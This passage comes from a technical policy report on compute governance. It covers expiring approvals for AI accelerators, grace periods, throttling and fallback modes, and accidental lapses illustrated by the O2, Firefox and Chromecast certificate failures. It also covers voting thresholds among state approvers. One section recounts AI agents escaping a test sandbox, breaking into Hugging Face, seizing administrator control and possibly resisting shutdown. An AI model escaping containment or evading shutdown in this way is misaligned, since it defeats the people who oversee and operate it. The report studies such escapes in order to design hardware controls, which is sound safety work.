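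Petrie's embedded security blocks add each new licence to the allowance they already hold, so they would need a ceiling on the total. Another remedy is to accept a renewal only shortly before the old approval ends. If the device accepts a 30-day renewal only in the last 10 days and adds it to the old expiry date, it never has more than 40 days left. An owner who renews as early as the rule allows will renew every 30 days. This is equivalent to a 40-day lifetime that restarts every 30 days. With a 7-day grace period, the delay is 47 days and the tolerance is 17 days.

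### Proposed lifetimes

The most specific proposal concerns firmware. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, the third of the ARIA reports, Aarne and Petrie (2025) suggest that each firmware update, along with the rules it contains, could last about three months. The earliest versions might last only one month, so that developers could correct bugs quickly. Each update would state its own lifetime, so the approvers could choose longer lifetimes as the firmware became more stable, or shorter ones if AI advanced so fast that the rules needed frequent changes.

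This scheme has no grace period. When the lifetime ends, the device locks down or switches to a restricted set of rules. If owners installed a new 90-day update every 30 days, the enforcement delay would be 90 days and the outage tolerance would be 60 days. With one-month firmware and weekly updates, they would be about 30 and 23 days.

The lifetime also limits how long an owner can keep using old rules. Aarne and Petrie describe a state that secretly delays an update until its rivals have installed theirs, and is then the only one able to break the new rules. With three-month lifetimes, that advantage could last for most of the three months. Approvals for link keys could expire much sooner, because the approver can renew them without writing new firmware. The approval in Petrie's 2024 example lasts just under a week.

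Much shorter periods are possible if the accelerator has its own connection to the approver. *5G CATS* (Rajaraman, Ladd and colleagues, 2026) proposes putting a 5G radio in the same package as the GPU. A verifier sends the chip timed challenges through a nearby base station, and a reply that takes too long suggests that someone is relaying the signal from another country. Each time the chip passes, it receives a signed "execution lease". When the lease expires, the chip stops computing until it passes another check.

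The leases replace a harsher rule in an earlier design, PowerCATS, which overwrote the chip's key after a failed check. Rajaraman and colleagues set the time limit so that one honest reply in a thousand would be too slow, which means every honest chip would eventually have lost its key under the earlier rule. With leases, an honest chip that fails a check loses at most one lease period. To catch a relay that fails only some of the checks, the verifier flags any chip that fails at least 9 of its last 1,000. An honest chip would fail that many by chance in about one in a million windows of 1,000 checks.

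Rajaraman and colleagues leave the length of the lease to policy, but the tolerance formula shows that it greatly affects how often honest accelerators stop. Take a cluster of 16,000 accelerators with one check per minute. If a lease lasts only until the next check, the tolerance is zero, and 16 honest accelerators, or one in 1,000, will stop every minute. If it lasts for two checks, an accelerator stops only after two failures in a row, which will happen somewhere in the cluster about once an hour. If it lasts for three, a stop will happen about once in 43 days. These figures assume that failures are independent. A fault at the base station would affect every accelerator at once, and a three-minute lease would not outlast it. The design has only been simulated, with a single device per base station.

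### The July 2026 attack as a test case

A recent incident shows how quickly a cut-off might have to work. Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents (models that carry out long tasks with software tools) broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI explains in its technical report that the agents ran on its models. They had escaped from an isolated environment during a cybersecurity test and were looking for material that would help them pass it.

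OpenAI found evidence of the connection on 20 July and began to shut the test down. By 23 July, according to internal reports, no workloads from the main model's family were still running. On 25 July, OpenAI stopped all training and use of the model. On 29 July, it shut down another version from the same family, which had carried little traffic.

Suppose OpenAI's accelerators had needed approvals, and an approver had withheld them from 20 July. Under the 30-day schedule, their approvals would have lapsed between 6 and 26 August. With a three-month lifetime and the same grace period, the last accelerator could have run until 25 October. The attack had ended a week before the decision, and OpenAI had stopped the model within days of it, so the lapse would have come too late to matter.

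A decision would have had to come before the attack, and there were several warnings.

| Warning | Days before 11 July | Would a 37-day delay have been short enough? |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May: a team at OpenAI sees agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission | 46 | Yes |
| 27 June: an alert leads to agents that are scanning the research network | 14 | No |
| 5 July: staff find that someone has taken administrator control of an internal software server | 6 | No |

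If an approver had stopped renewals on 26 May, every accelerator would have lapsed by 2 July. The approval lifetime plus the grace period (L + G) would have had to be 14 days or less after the June warning, and 6 days or less after the July warning. A three-month lifetime would have been too long in all three cases.

But nobody had decided to stop anything. The staff on call in June advised that the test could continue, and OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July after making some repairs. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them. An outside approver would have known even less, because the warnings were internal. The attack became public only when Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI had still not connected it to its tests.

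A lapse is more useful when the operator is unwilling or unable to stop the machines. By 19 July, some agents had administrator control over a cluster in OpenAI's research environment. Agents with that much control might interfere with an ordinary shutdown, but they could not sign an approval. Accelerators whose approvals lasted two or three days would have stopped soon afterwards, whatever had happened to the host computers. This would have halted everything running on them, including the model version that OpenAI overlooked until 29 July and any unrelated work. To interrupt a three-day attack, however, the approver would have needed to set lifetimes of about a day and detect the attack almost immediately.

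### How a grace period differs from a longer lifetime

L and G appear in both formulas only as a sum, so a 37-day approval with no grace period has the same delay and tolerance as a 30-day approval with a 7-day grace period. The grace period makes a difference only if something changes when it begins.

The mildest change is a warning. In the example, the owner should know by day 20 that a renewal has failed, but can miss one error message among thousands. On day 30, the guard processor could warn every user of the cluster that the links will close in a week. Developers would then have time to save their work. A sudden loss of keys destroys everything a training job has computed since its last saved copy.

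During the grace period, the guard processor could also block new jobs. It already helps set up the encrypted links for each job, so it could keep replacing the keys of existing groups but not form new groups. A nearly finished training run could then end normally. The rule would hardly affect a chatbot service, though, because the service can count as one job that accepts new questions for months.

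A third possibility is to slow the accelerator during the grace period. If it runs at a fraction s of full speed, the most work an owner can do after a refusal is the equivalent of L + sG days at full speed. In the example, running at a quarter of full speed lowers this from 37 days to just under 32. An honest owner still has 17 days to restore contact, the last 7 of them at reduced speed.

The approver could use the saving to offer a longer grace period. Twenty-eight days at quarter speed allow no more work than 7 days at full speed, but would raise the outage tolerance from 17 days to 38. The accelerator might then take 58 days to stop completely. That delay is more acceptable if the approver wants to limit total computing, as with a large training run, than if it wants to prevent any use, as with a stolen chip.

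If the accelerator still runs at full speed during the grace period, owners may treat that period as part of the approval lifetime and renew every 37 days. To discourage this, the guard processor could subtract any grace days used from the next approval. Restarting the accelerator must also not reset the grace period, or an owner could extend it indefinitely.

Ideally, an owner would get the grace period during an outage but not after a refusal. The approver could sign a refusal that ended the grace period immediately. This would work only if the owner delivered the refusal, and an owner who wanted to keep running would discard it.

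### NVIDIA's licence leases

NVIDIA already combines leases, grace periods and throttling in its vGPU software, which divides a GPU among several virtual machines (simulated computers). Each virtual machine requests a licence from a server when it starts and returns it when it shuts down. According to NVIDIA's *Licensing*, a virtual machine that starts without a licence has full capability for 20 minutes, then its computing speed falls to an idle level.

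A virtual machine that had a licence and then lost contact with the server has much longer. NVIDIA allows it seven days at full capability if the server is NVIDIA's own cloud service, and customers with their own servers can change the period. Full speed returns as soon as the machine obtains a valid licence. The distinction is sensible because a machine that recently held a licence has probably suffered a fault, while there is no evidence that a machine that never had one is entitled to run. A guard processor could make the same distinction.

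An older NVIDIA release, version 16, reduced performance in stages. After 20 minutes without a licence, it capped the display at 15 frames per second and slowed programs that use CUDA, NVIDIA's system for general computing on GPUs. After 24 hours, the cap fell to 3 frames per second and CUDA stopped working. The software measured both periods from the time the virtual machine started, so under that rule alone, someone who restarted the machine every 19 minutes would never reach the 20-minute limit.

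For sites without a connection to NVIDIA, the enforcement delay depends on more than the grace period. To protect itself against an outage at NVIDIA, a customer can run a licence server in its own data centre, or link up to nine so that another takes over if one fails. The file that authorises a local server is valid for three years, according to NVIDIA's guide to its licence system. If NVIDIA decided to stop supplying a customer the day after it downloaded the file, the local server could keep issuing licences for almost three years. A regulator that let data centres run their own renewal servers would face the same problem. It would need to limit how long each server stayed authorised, and the full delay would be that period plus the lifetime of the last approval and the grace period.

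NVIDIA enforces these terms through software. As with Intel On Demand, a regulator would need stronger protection against the owner.

### Full cut-off, throttling and fallback modes

After the grace period, the guard processor can close the links completely, slow them down, or allow only certain kinds of work.

| Response to a lapse | What the owner can still do | What the guard processor has to do |
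|---|---|---|
| Full cut-off | Nothing that needs a link | Erase all the keys and make no new ones |
| Throttling | Any kind of work, slowly | Limit the speed or the amount of data |
| Fallback mode | Small or previously approved workloads | Check the size of the group, its outside traffic or the program |

A full cut-off is the easiest to build and to inspect, because the guard processor does not have to determine what the accelerator is doing. It is also the only one of the three that suits Petrie's security blocks, which have no information about the size of the workload. But an accidental lapse affects a hospital with one server as severely as an AI company with 16,000 accelerators.

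Throttling leaves the hospital with some computing power, but it leaves the company with far more. At a tenth of their normal speed, 16,000 accelerators can do as much arithmetic as 1,600 at full speed, which is not far below the 2,048 on which DeepSeek trained its V3 model. To stop a company of that size, the approver would have to throttle so heavily that a small owner could do almost nothing, as NVIDIA does with its idle level.

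Slowing the links instead of the arithmetic affects some kinds of work much more than others. Moving 100 gigabytes over an H100's NVLink connections takes about 0.11 seconds at full speed and almost two minutes at a thousandth of that speed. A large training job that exchanged this much data at every step would become impractical, but a chatbot on a single accelerator would barely slow down because it sends and receives so little data.

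A fallback mode limits the size or type of work a chip can do. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) includes a simple version, in which chips share certificates periodically and keep only limited functions if a confirmation does not arrive in time. Aarne and Petrie go further with a "baseline ruleset", a permanent set of restrictive rules that a device returns to when its current firmware and rules expire. These rules would always allow any computation on a small enough scale.

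### The case for a baseline ruleset

Aarne and Petrie compare the baseline to a bill of rights. If small computations are always possible, the approvers cannot use the system to suppress every copy of a small model they dislike. The hospital in the earlier example could also keep its diagnostic software running through an outage of any length.

The baseline also lowers the stakes when approvers disagree. Without a baseline, a failure to agree on the next update would eventually shut down every device. If the baseline allowed most uses other than AI research and development, Aarne and Petrie think a separate way to extend old approvals by majority vote might not be needed. States might also accept being outvoted on new rules, since they could fall back on the baseline. But major states would probably still refuse to give up frontier AI research indefinitely.

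Another option is to require renewals only for accelerators used in research. Those that run finished models could continue without renewal, under baseline restrictions that prevented their use for research. A lapse in approval would then stop new training runs without switching off services that people rely on.

With session keys, a baseline based on size could work roughly as follows. This sequence is a reconstruction, and the numbers are only examples.

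1. When the approval lapses, the guard processor erases all its link keys.
2. It makes new keys only for a fixed group of, say, eight accelerators, and refuses to join a second group.
3. It keeps the connection to the host computer open, but limits the traffic between the group and the outside to one megabyte per second.

At that rate, the owner would need about 32 hours to load a 115-gigabyte model, and could then use it to answer questions for as long as the hardware lasted. Several groups could still try to train a model together, but each full exchange of results of that size would also take 32 hours. The main threat would come from training methods that rarely exchange data.

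### Its costs

Aarne and Petrie expect a baseline ruleset to be technically very challenging in early versions of the hardware, and suggest adding it later. A guard processor only has to erase keys for a full cut-off, but for a baseline it has to confirm that the group is actually small, that none of its chips is secretly being used with another group, and that no other data path leads out. If the baseline also allows particular models of any size, the guard processor has to identify each model and check that its safeguards are running. The approvers would have to be confident that such a model would remain safe for many years, since they could not withdraw a permanent permission if someone later discovered a dangerous use for it.

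A limit on size also does little against harm from many small groups. The owner of 16,000 accelerators could divide them into 2,000 groups of eight and run a separate copy of a model on each. The agents in the July attack coordinated through short text notes on a shared server, which a limit of one megabyte per second would not have slowed. If their model had fitted on eight accelerators, the fallback mode in this example would have let them continue.

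The most serious problem is that the approvers may be unable to repair a faulty baseline. They normally compel updates by withholding renewals, but this doesn't work on a device in fallback mode, which has already lost its approval. If the device needed an update before it could enter fallback mode, the approvers could disable it by withholding the update, and the owner would no longer be guaranteed any use of it.

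Suppose someone finds a flaw in the restricted mode that lets a group grow from eight members to a thousand. The approvers can sign a correction, but any owner who wants to exploit the flaw will refuse to install it. The owner may even let valid approvals lapse on purpose, because the restricted mode now limits them less than approved operation does.

Even a flawless limit can become too generous. Aarne and Petrie point out that better algorithms could eventually make computations below a fixed threshold dangerous. A group of eight accelerators that seems harmless when made may be able to do much more five years later, and the approvers could not lower the limit without the owner's cooperation.

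A compromise would give the fallback mode its own expiry date, perhaps two years after the last approval. Owners would then have two years to settle a dispute or survive a breakdown of the renewal service, and the approvers could be sure that a faulty baseline would eventually disappear. In the formulas, this is a second grace period of two years with reduced functions. Owners would no longer have a permanent right to the fallback mode, and after two years the approvers could again switch off every accelerator by not renewing its approval.

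## How legitimate accelerators lapse by accident

An approval can run out even though nobody has decided to stop the accelerator. The owner has followed the rules and the approver is willing to renew, but no valid approval reaches the guard processor in time. The accelerator is then stranded, meaning it has lapsed even though its owner was entitled to renewal. Its guard processor erases the link keys just as it would after a refusal.

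### Causes of a stranded accelerator

| Cause | Example | Accelerators affected | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed device | A guard processor with damaged memory rejects a valid approval | One, or all that share the guard processor | Service or replace the device |
| Missed renewal at a site | A courier is late, or a program that loads approvals crashes | Those at the site whose approvals end before the delivery | Deliver the approvals |
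| Failed renewal service | The approver's servers are down for longer than the outage tolerance | All customers of the service, as their approvals run out | Restore the service or use another route |
| Expired or lost signing key | The approver can no longer sign anything that the devices accept | Every device that relies on the key | Make the devices accept a new key or certificate |

A clock that loses the date when its battery dies belongs in the first row. To address the third row, Petrie suggests that the regulator sign the licences and that chip manufacturers distribute them from their existing servers. If those servers failed, the regulator could send the same files by another route. If the approver loses its private key, however, another route won't help, because nobody can sign new approvals. Approvals already signed stay valid.

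A signing key can also expire. A bare public key has no end date, but organisations usually distribute keys in certificates, which are signed files that list a key's owner and validity period. Certificates form a chain in which the root certificate's private key, normally kept offline, signs an intermediate certificate, whose own key signs the certificates for the keys in daily use. If the intermediate certificate expires, a device that checks its expiry date will reject everything that depends on it.

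The effect on accelerators would depend on when the guard processor makes this check. If it checks the approver's certificate only while loading an approval, the accelerator can still use up its current approval. If it repeats the check continuously, every accelerator lapses as soon as the certificate expires.

### Three expired certificates

No accelerators with expiring link keys are publicly known to be in regular service, so the best evidence on accidental lapses comes from certificates that expired in other products.

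On 6 December 2018, the British mobile operator O2 lost its data services. Ofcom's *O2 network outage* (2019), the telecoms regulator's decision on the case, traces the failure to a certificate built into Ericsson software that managed phones' connections. The software failed when the certificate expired at 04:30. The outage lasted almost 23 hours and affected all 25 million of O2's direct customers, plus customers of other companies that used its network. O2 called in its incident team within 20 minutes, but finding a successful fix took about 12 hours. Engineers then restored the services in phases to avoid overloading the network. The repair took place in O2's core network, and Ofcom mentions no update that customers had to download.

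Ericsson's *Update on software issue impacting certain customers* (2018) also named an expired certificate as the main cause. According to Mobile World Live's *Ericsson takes blame for widespread outages*, the Japanese operator SoftBank said Ericsson had told it of affected operators in 11 countries, and that the certificates had been in use for only nine months. Ofcom concluded that O2 had taken all appropriate steps. Nobody had warned O2 about the built-in certificate, and its acceptance tests could not be expected to reveal the error. An accelerator's owner would be in the same position if a guard processor contained an undisclosed expiry date.

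The Firefox failure of 4 May 2019 disabled add-ons, small programs that extend the browser. Firefox accepts only signed add-ons, and nearly all the signatures depended on one intermediate certificate, which expired just after 01:00 UTC (Mozilla, *Technical Details on the Recent Firefox Add-on Outage*, 2019). Each copy of Firefox checked its add-ons about once every 24 hours, at different times, so some users noticed the problem much later than others. Saint-Andre and Miller (2019), in *Firefox Add-On Outage Technical Report*, put the number of affected users in the millions.

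Mozilla first sent out a change that suppressed the checks, to protect users whose add-ons were still working. It also needed a new certificate, but the root key was in an offline security device, so an engineer had to drive to the site. The new certificate had the same name and public key as the old one, so the existing signatures became valid again without any change to the 15,000 add-ons. The fix was ready in less than nine hours and took another 6 to 12 hours to reach most users, whose browsers had to be online to receive it. It could not reach Firefox on Android or users who had turned off the delivery system. Mooney's *Add-ons Incident Retrospective Summary* dates the last fix to 24 May.

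Mozilla had known the expiry date for two years, and Saint-Andre and Miller report that a replacement certificate already existed. The teams running the signing systems believed that Firefox did not check the expiry dates of signing certificates, but it did check the expiry date of the intermediate certificate. Mozilla's *Add-Ons Outage Post-Mortem Result* (2019) adds that the test plan did not cover Firefox's behavior at future dates. Saint-Andre and Miller recommend setting the clocks of test machines ahead. Makers of guard processors could do the same before sealing the first enclosure.

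In March 2025, Google's second-generation Chromecast and Chromecast Audio, which stream video and sound to televisions and speakers, stopped working properly. PhoneArena's *Is your Chromecast still dead after last week's outage?* (2025) reports that a certificate authority Google used to authenticate the devices had expired, and that every device of both models was affected. Google's public updates do not include the number of devices. Cluley (2025), in *Chromecast chaos*, quotes an error message that described the device as untrusted and gave outdated firmware as a possible cause. Many owners did a factory reset and then could not set the device up again.

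Google (2025) acknowledged the problem on 10 March, began sending out new firmware on 13 March and expected it to reach all users the next day. A device had to be connected to receive it. Owners who had reset their devices also needed a new version of the phone app, which did not reach everyone until 20 March. A user in the same forum thread described working around the problem by changing the date on the phone running the app. A guard processor has to block date changes like this, so an honest owner could not use the workaround either.

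### How far the comparison holds

The three cases show that one expiry date can stop a whole product line or several national networks at once, and that repairs take between a day and a few weeks. They cannot show how often such failures happen, because they became well known for their severity.

An approval that lasts a week or a month would also need renewal far more often than these certificates, which last for years. Staff and software would get regular practice, so each routine renewal should be less likely to fail. But the approver's signing key would probably last for years, and replacing it would be as rare as replacing Mozilla's certificate.

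A guard processor that honored accepted approvals until they expired would also give the approver time to make repairs. Under the 30-day schedule in the previous section, every accelerator would keep working through a 17-day outage, which is longer than the O2 and Chromecast repairs took but slightly shorter than the 20 days until Mozilla's last fix.

Mozilla could relax its own check while it worked on a repair, but an approver could not safely do the same. If an approver could remotely tell all guard processors to ignore expiry dates, anyone who stole that power could unlock every accelerator. An emergency extension would therefore need the same signatures as any other approval, and the approver could not issue one if the fault lay in the signing key.

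### One lapse among thousands

Suppose that each guard processor in a cluster has a probability p of lapsing by accident in one round of renewals, even after repeated attempts. If the failures are independent, the probability of at least one lapse among n guard processors is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For 10,000 guard processors and a probability of 1 in 100,000, this is 1 − 0.99999¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰, or about 9.5%. With weekly renewals, the owner of a single accelerator would expect one lapse in about 1,900 years, while the owner of the cluster would expect about five a year.

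One lapse can stop the whole cluster because large training jobs are synchronous, with each accelerator needing the others' results before it can start the next step. According to *AIReSim* (2026), which presents a simulator of failures in AI clusters, operators usually respond to a failed task by loading the last checkpoint, a saved copy of the job's state, onto a different server and restarting the entire job.

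Operators already deal with such failures often. *MoFa* (2025) counts 419 unexpected failures during 54 days of Meta's Llama 3 run on 16,384 accelerators, or about one every three hours. With weekly renewals and the same 1-in-100,000 probability, accidental lapses would have added about 1.3 failures over that period. Independent lapses are therefore a small problem for a large developer, if the guard processors are as reliable as this example assumes. One of Petrie and Aarne's design goals is that false alarms be rare, but they do not specify a rate.

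### Why shared causes matter more

The calculation leaves out faults that affect all the guard processors together. Suppose that in each round there is also a 1-in-1,000 chance that the renewal service fails for long enough to strand the whole cluster. The probability of at least one lapse rises only from 9.5% to 9.6%, but the average number of stranded accelerators per round rises from 0.1 to about 10, because the rare shared failure strands all 10,000. A cluster operator who counted only how often jobs stopped would barely notice the difference.

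Spare accelerators help with independent failures. In the example with 10,000 guard processors, one spare reduces the probability of having too few working accelerators from 9.5% to about 0.5%. The job must still restart, but the operator doesn't need to find a replacement first. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026) describes keeping a few GPUs on standby for this purpose. With 100,000 GPUs, a failure occurs every 18 minutes, and if each recovery took 10 minutes, the cluster would spend about 44% of its time training.

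A spare needs its own current approval, and the other guard processors must have permission to exchange keys with it. Petrie and Aarne point out that spares are easier to use in a rack such as the NVL72, where accelerators connect through central switches, than in the grid of Google's TPU chips, where one failed device disrupts the routes between others. If the approver's key expires, the spares lapse along with everything else.

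Staggered expiry dates spread the effect of an outage, but they do not reduce the average number of lapses. Under the 30-day schedule, with renewals every 20 days, an accelerator has between 17 and 37 days left at any moment. Suppose the renewal service fails for 20 days:

- If all 10,000 accelerators renew on the same day, there is a 15% chance that the outage strands all of them and an 85% chance that it strands none.
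- If their renewal dates are spread evenly over the 20 days, about 1,500 accelerators will lapse and 8,500 will keep running.

On average, 1,500 accelerators lapse in both cases. The second case is much better for thousands of small, separate services, because most keep running and everyone else learns of the problem from the first lapses. But it is worse for a training job that needs all 10,000 accelerators, since a 15% chance of stopping becomes a near certainty. A sensible compromise is to give all the accelerators in one job the same date, and other jobs and the spares different dates.

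Staggered approvals cannot protect against a signing certificate that expires for every accelerator on the same date. The guard processors could hold two approver keys whose certificates expire years apart, and accept approvals signed with either. If the approver forgot to replace the first key, it could keep signing with the second.

### A control channel for renewals

A lapsed guard processor cannot receive a renewal over a link whose keys it has erased. It needs a control channel, a separate low-speed connection that stays open after a lapse. In Petrie's 2024 design, a chip that has stopped computing can still request and accept a licence, and a guard processor could do the same through the server's management module. That module is off the main data path, which is an advantage for renewals even though it makes monitoring traffic harder.

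The control channel must end at the guard processor, because even a slow connection to the accelerator would let the owner run a language model after approval lapses. The guard processor should accept only approvals, firmware updates and corrections to its clock or keys, and send only its identity, its status and any random challenge.

The renewal channel also must not depend on whatever has failed. If it required a secure session with its own certificate, the expiry of that certificate could block the renewal. Renewal would also be blocked if the program that fetched approvals ran on the cut-off accelerators, or if its files were on storage that only they could reach. An unencrypted channel would be enough, except in designs where the approval contains secret key material. Mozilla similarly concluded after its outage that it needed a quick way to send updates when everything else was down.

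With a control channel in place, recovery could proceed as follows. The sequence is a reconstruction:

1. The guard processor reports its device ID, the reason for the lapse and, if necessary, a random challenge.
2. The operator obtains an approval on another computer and loads it through the control channel.
3. The guard processor checks the approval, clears the accelerator's memory and makes new session keys.
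4. It exchanges keys with the other guard processors in the cluster.
5. The operator tests the links, loads the last checkpoint and restarts the job.

The reason reported in step 1 matters because the wrong repair can do further damage, as the Chromecast resets did. "Approval expired" and "approver's certificate expired" need different repairs, and neither requires the owner to erase the device.

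After a shared failure, thousands of accelerators need step 2 at once. Mozilla decided against re-signing its 15,000 add-ons partly because its signing service was not built for that volume. An approver that issues a separate file for each device should therefore test whether it can sign for all of them in a day. It could also restore service in phases, as O2 did.

### Lost work and lost time

Frequent checkpoints reduce the work that a restarted job has to repeat, but saving them takes time. *SPARe* (2026), which concerns training on more than 100,000 GPUs, gives a formula for the interval that keeps a system available for the largest share of the time:

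T_c = T_s + √(T_s² + 2T_s(T_f + T_r))

Here T_c is the time between checkpoints, T_s the time needed to save one, T_f the average time between failures and T_r the time needed to restart. If saving takes 1 minute, failures come every 3 hours and a restart takes 10 minutes, the best checkpoint interval is about 20 minutes. A failure then destroys about 10 minutes of work on average, or about 2,800 accelerator-hours on 16,384 accelerators.

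A lapse can do less damage than this if the guard processor passes its deadline to the training software, which can then save a checkpoint a few minutes before the links close. The software gets no such warning if the guard processor crashes.

Idle time could waste far more computing. If a shared failure closed the same cluster for 23 hours, the length of the O2 outage, the owner would lose about 377,000 accelerator-hours, more than 130 times the work lost since the checkpoint.

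### When the approver no longer exists

Accelerators will eventually lapse permanently if their approver can no longer sign renewals and nobody else can. This could happen because a regulator closes, a manufacturer goes bankrupt, a treaty collapses, or a fire or faulty security device destroys the only copy of a signing key. Google repaired the Chromecasts even though it had already discontinued the product line. If the company had disappeared, nobody could have issued the new firmware.

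The simplest protection is to require only some of the approvers to sign. Aarne and Petrie propose that changing the rules should require every approver's signature, but extending the lifetime of the current rules should require only a majority. If one of five approvers were lost, the rules could not be changed, but any three of the other four could keep the accelerators running. If three were lost, the remaining two could neither change the rules nor extend them.

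The unanimity rule also makes it hard to replace a missing approver. Petrie and Aarne note that an update can change the list of authorised signers, but if every signer must approve that update, the missing one would have to approve its own removal. They allow different kinds of update to require different numbers of signatures, so a majority could be allowed to replace a missing signer. An approver that expects to close could also authorise a successor's key while it still has its own. This does not work if the key is built into the chip's circuits, as in Petrie's embedded security blocks.

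If an accelerator unlocked itself after, say, a year without messages from the approver, any owner who had lost approval could disconnect it and wait. The guard processor cannot distinguish an approver that has vanished from an owner who is blocking the approver's messages. A release date ten years after manufacture would be safer, because the hardware would by then be far behind the newest chips, but it would not help an owner whose approver disappeared in the second year.

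The approver could also sign permanent approvals in advance and deposit them with trustees, who would publish them if the approver ceased to exist. A leak would unlock every accelerator the approvals cover. The approver could reduce this risk by encrypting the approvals and splitting the key among the trustees, so that several of them had to cooperate to decrypt them.

### Hospitals and other critical users

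A large developer can restart a training job from a checkpoint, but a hospital that uses a model to prioritise emergency scans needs an answer within minutes. It may have only one or two servers and nobody on duty at night who understands guard processors. The 1-in-100,000 failure that a large cluster handles by switching to a spare would very rarely happen at the hospital, but it would stop the service completely.

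Two servers with different renewal dates would help. Under the 30-day schedule, a single server is guaranteed to survive only a 17-day outage. If the hospital renews its second server 10 days after the first, at least one always has 27 days or more left on its approval. This protects the hospital without delaying enforcement any further. The hospital could also keep one unused approval in reserve for each server, but this would lengthen the enforcement delay by the lifetime of that approval.

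Both servers would still fail if they shared a signing certificate and it expired. The hospital therefore needs a way to work without the accelerators, such as running a smaller model on ordinary processors or having doctors read the scans in order of arrival. A fallback mode for small groups of accelerators would also keep the service running.

A hospital that rents accelerators from a cloud company has no control over their renewal dates. Ofcom faced a similar question with O2 and its supplier. Under its guidance, a network provider that outsources work is still responsible for keeping the service available. Ofcom now expects providers to get specific assurances from suppliers about how they manage certificates, and asks how they handle expiry dates. A health regulator could require the same of hospitals and their cloud companies, including a list of every certificate and key the accelerators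 depend on, with its expiry date and the name of the person responsible for replacing it.

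## Who can withhold a renewal, and what limits them

A regulator usually has to act to stop a business, for example by revoking a licence or going to court. If accelerators need regular renewals, the regulator can stop them by doing nothing. Anyone who can block the signatures required for renewal can shut accelerators down without announcing a decision or giving a reason.

The number of signatures a renewal needs determines who can withhold it. If it needs k signatures from a group of n approvers, any k of them can grant it, and any n − k + 1 can block it. A higher k makes improper approvals harder to obtain, but it also lets a smaller group shut accelerators down.

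### A single approver

A national regulator could act quickly. Chip owners in the same country could challenge a refusal in court, but owners abroad might not be able to. The regulator's government could also use renewals as leverage in a trade dispute unrelated to AI.

The manufacturer is already close to having the power to withhold renewals. NVIDIA's GPUs run only firmware that NVIDIA has signed, so the company could add an approval check to an update, although owners of existing chips could decline to install it. A manufacturer has commercial reasons to misuse renewals. For example, it could cut off old accelerators to sell new ones. It also has to obey its own government, so a foreign buyer who trusts the company still has to worry about what that government might order.

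Aarne and Petrie expect the approvers in an international system to be major states or groups of states. The factory would store the approvers' public keys in each guard processor during assembly. Aarne and Petrie wrote mainly about approving firmware updates that contain rules for AI development, but the same thresholds could apply to approvals for link keys.

### Three approvers at each threshold

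Suppose three states join a treaty under which every accelerator needs signed renewals. If one state's signature is enough, any state can keep its own accelerators running after the other two have agreed to stop them. If all three must sign, any one state can stop everyone's accelerators by refusing to sign. If two must sign, no state can do either alone.

The rough comparison below assumes that in each round of renewals, each state has a 5% chance of not signing, for whatever reason, and a 1% chance that a thief has its private key. It also assumes that all these events are independent.

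| Signatures required | Who can stop the accelerators | Chance that a renewal fails | Chance that a thief can forge one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 3 | All three states together | 0.01% | 3% |
| 2 of 3 | Any two states | 0.7% | 0.03% |
| 3 of 3 | Any one state | 14% | 0.0001% |

Real states would not act independently. If A and B are allies that always vote alike, the two-signature rule lets them decide every renewal, whatever C does. The chance of a failed renewal then rises to 5%, the chance that they don't sign.

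The approvers could also have different numbers of votes. Aarne and Petrie suggest that even a large multinational company might have enough bargaining power to obtain one. To block a decision alone, a state needs n − k + 1 votes. If a renewal needs 67 votes out of 100, for example, the state needs 34. (Aarne and Petrie give the number as n − k, but with 33 votes against, the other 67 would be just enough.)

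They doubt that a major state would accept fewer votes than it needs to block a decision. The others could then pass a rule that slowed a type of accelerator used mainly by that state, perhaps to force it to share its AI technology. But a state that didn't know whether it would be in the majority might accept the risk, because the same voting rule would protect it from any single state that became too powerful. Smaller states could have a say by joining a bloc that acts as one approver.

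### The hostage problem

Under Aarne and Petrie's scheme from the previous section, a majority of approvers can extend the current rules, but new rules need every approver's signature. The majority rule helps when an approver disappears and also when one deliberately refuses to sign.

Suppose extensions also needed all three signatures, and the current rules expired on 1 September. C could refuse to sign anything until A and B gave in to some unrelated demand. If they didn't, every accelerator would lock down.

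If C refused to sign, its own accelerators would lock down too, which should discourage the threat. But if A owned 60% of the accelerators, B 30% and C 10%, C would lose far less than A and B. Aarne and Petrie consider it particularly dangerous if C has secretly found a way around the guard processors on its own accelerators. C could then disable everyone else's accelerators by refusing to sign, and keep using its own.

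If an extension needs only a majority, A and B can sign it without C, so C cannot stop the accelerators by refusing to sign. The accelerators keep running under the old rules, and C can still block a change to those rules.

Requiring unanimity can favour either caution or risk, depending on what happens when the approvers disagree. If the old rules continue, the state most willing to take risks sets the limit, because any new restriction needs its consent. Aarne and Petrie note that a larger group will probably include an even more risk-tolerant member and will take longer to agree. If the accelerators stop instead, the most cautious state sets the limit, because it can halt them by refusing approval.

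Majority extensions reduce a cautious state's bargaining power. If C thinks the rules are too weak, A and B can still renew them every three months without its agreement.

### When two of the three work together

The majority rule does not protect C if A and B refuse together. C cannot extend the rules alone, so A and B can make demands of C. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge this weakness, which is greatest when there are few approvers.

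Adding a fourth approver would not make it harder to block an extension, because a majority would then be three and two approvers could still block it. With five approvers, a majority would still be three, so it would take three to block an extension.

How much A and B lose by carrying out the threat depends on whether an approval covers one device or all of them. If each approval names a single device, A and B can renew their own accelerators and refuse C's, and they lose nothing unless C has some other way to retaliate. If one approval covers every accelerator, A and B can either sign nothing and lose their own accelerators as well, or sign an approval and keep the file from C. The file would be hard to keep secret for long, since a single leaked copy would bring all of C's accelerators back into service.

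Some people might welcome a group's ability to block renewals. Aarne and Petrie mention that a group could use it to demand a fairer distribution of AI's benefits or stricter safety rules. The guard processor has no way to distinguish such demands from extortion.

### Secret extensions of old rules

If extensions need too few signatures, an approver can also abuse them to keep using old rules. Suppose all three states sign version 8 of the rules in June because researchers have discovered a new danger. A then secretly signs an extension of version 7 and loads it in some of its own data centres. The accelerators there cannot detect that version 8 exists, so A can continue work that the new rules prohibit while B and C obey them.

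If an extension needs only one signature, A can grant it alone. If it needs two, A must persuade B to sign as well. Requiring all three signatures would prevent the abuse, but it would bring back the hostage problem, because any one party could block an extension by refusing to sign.

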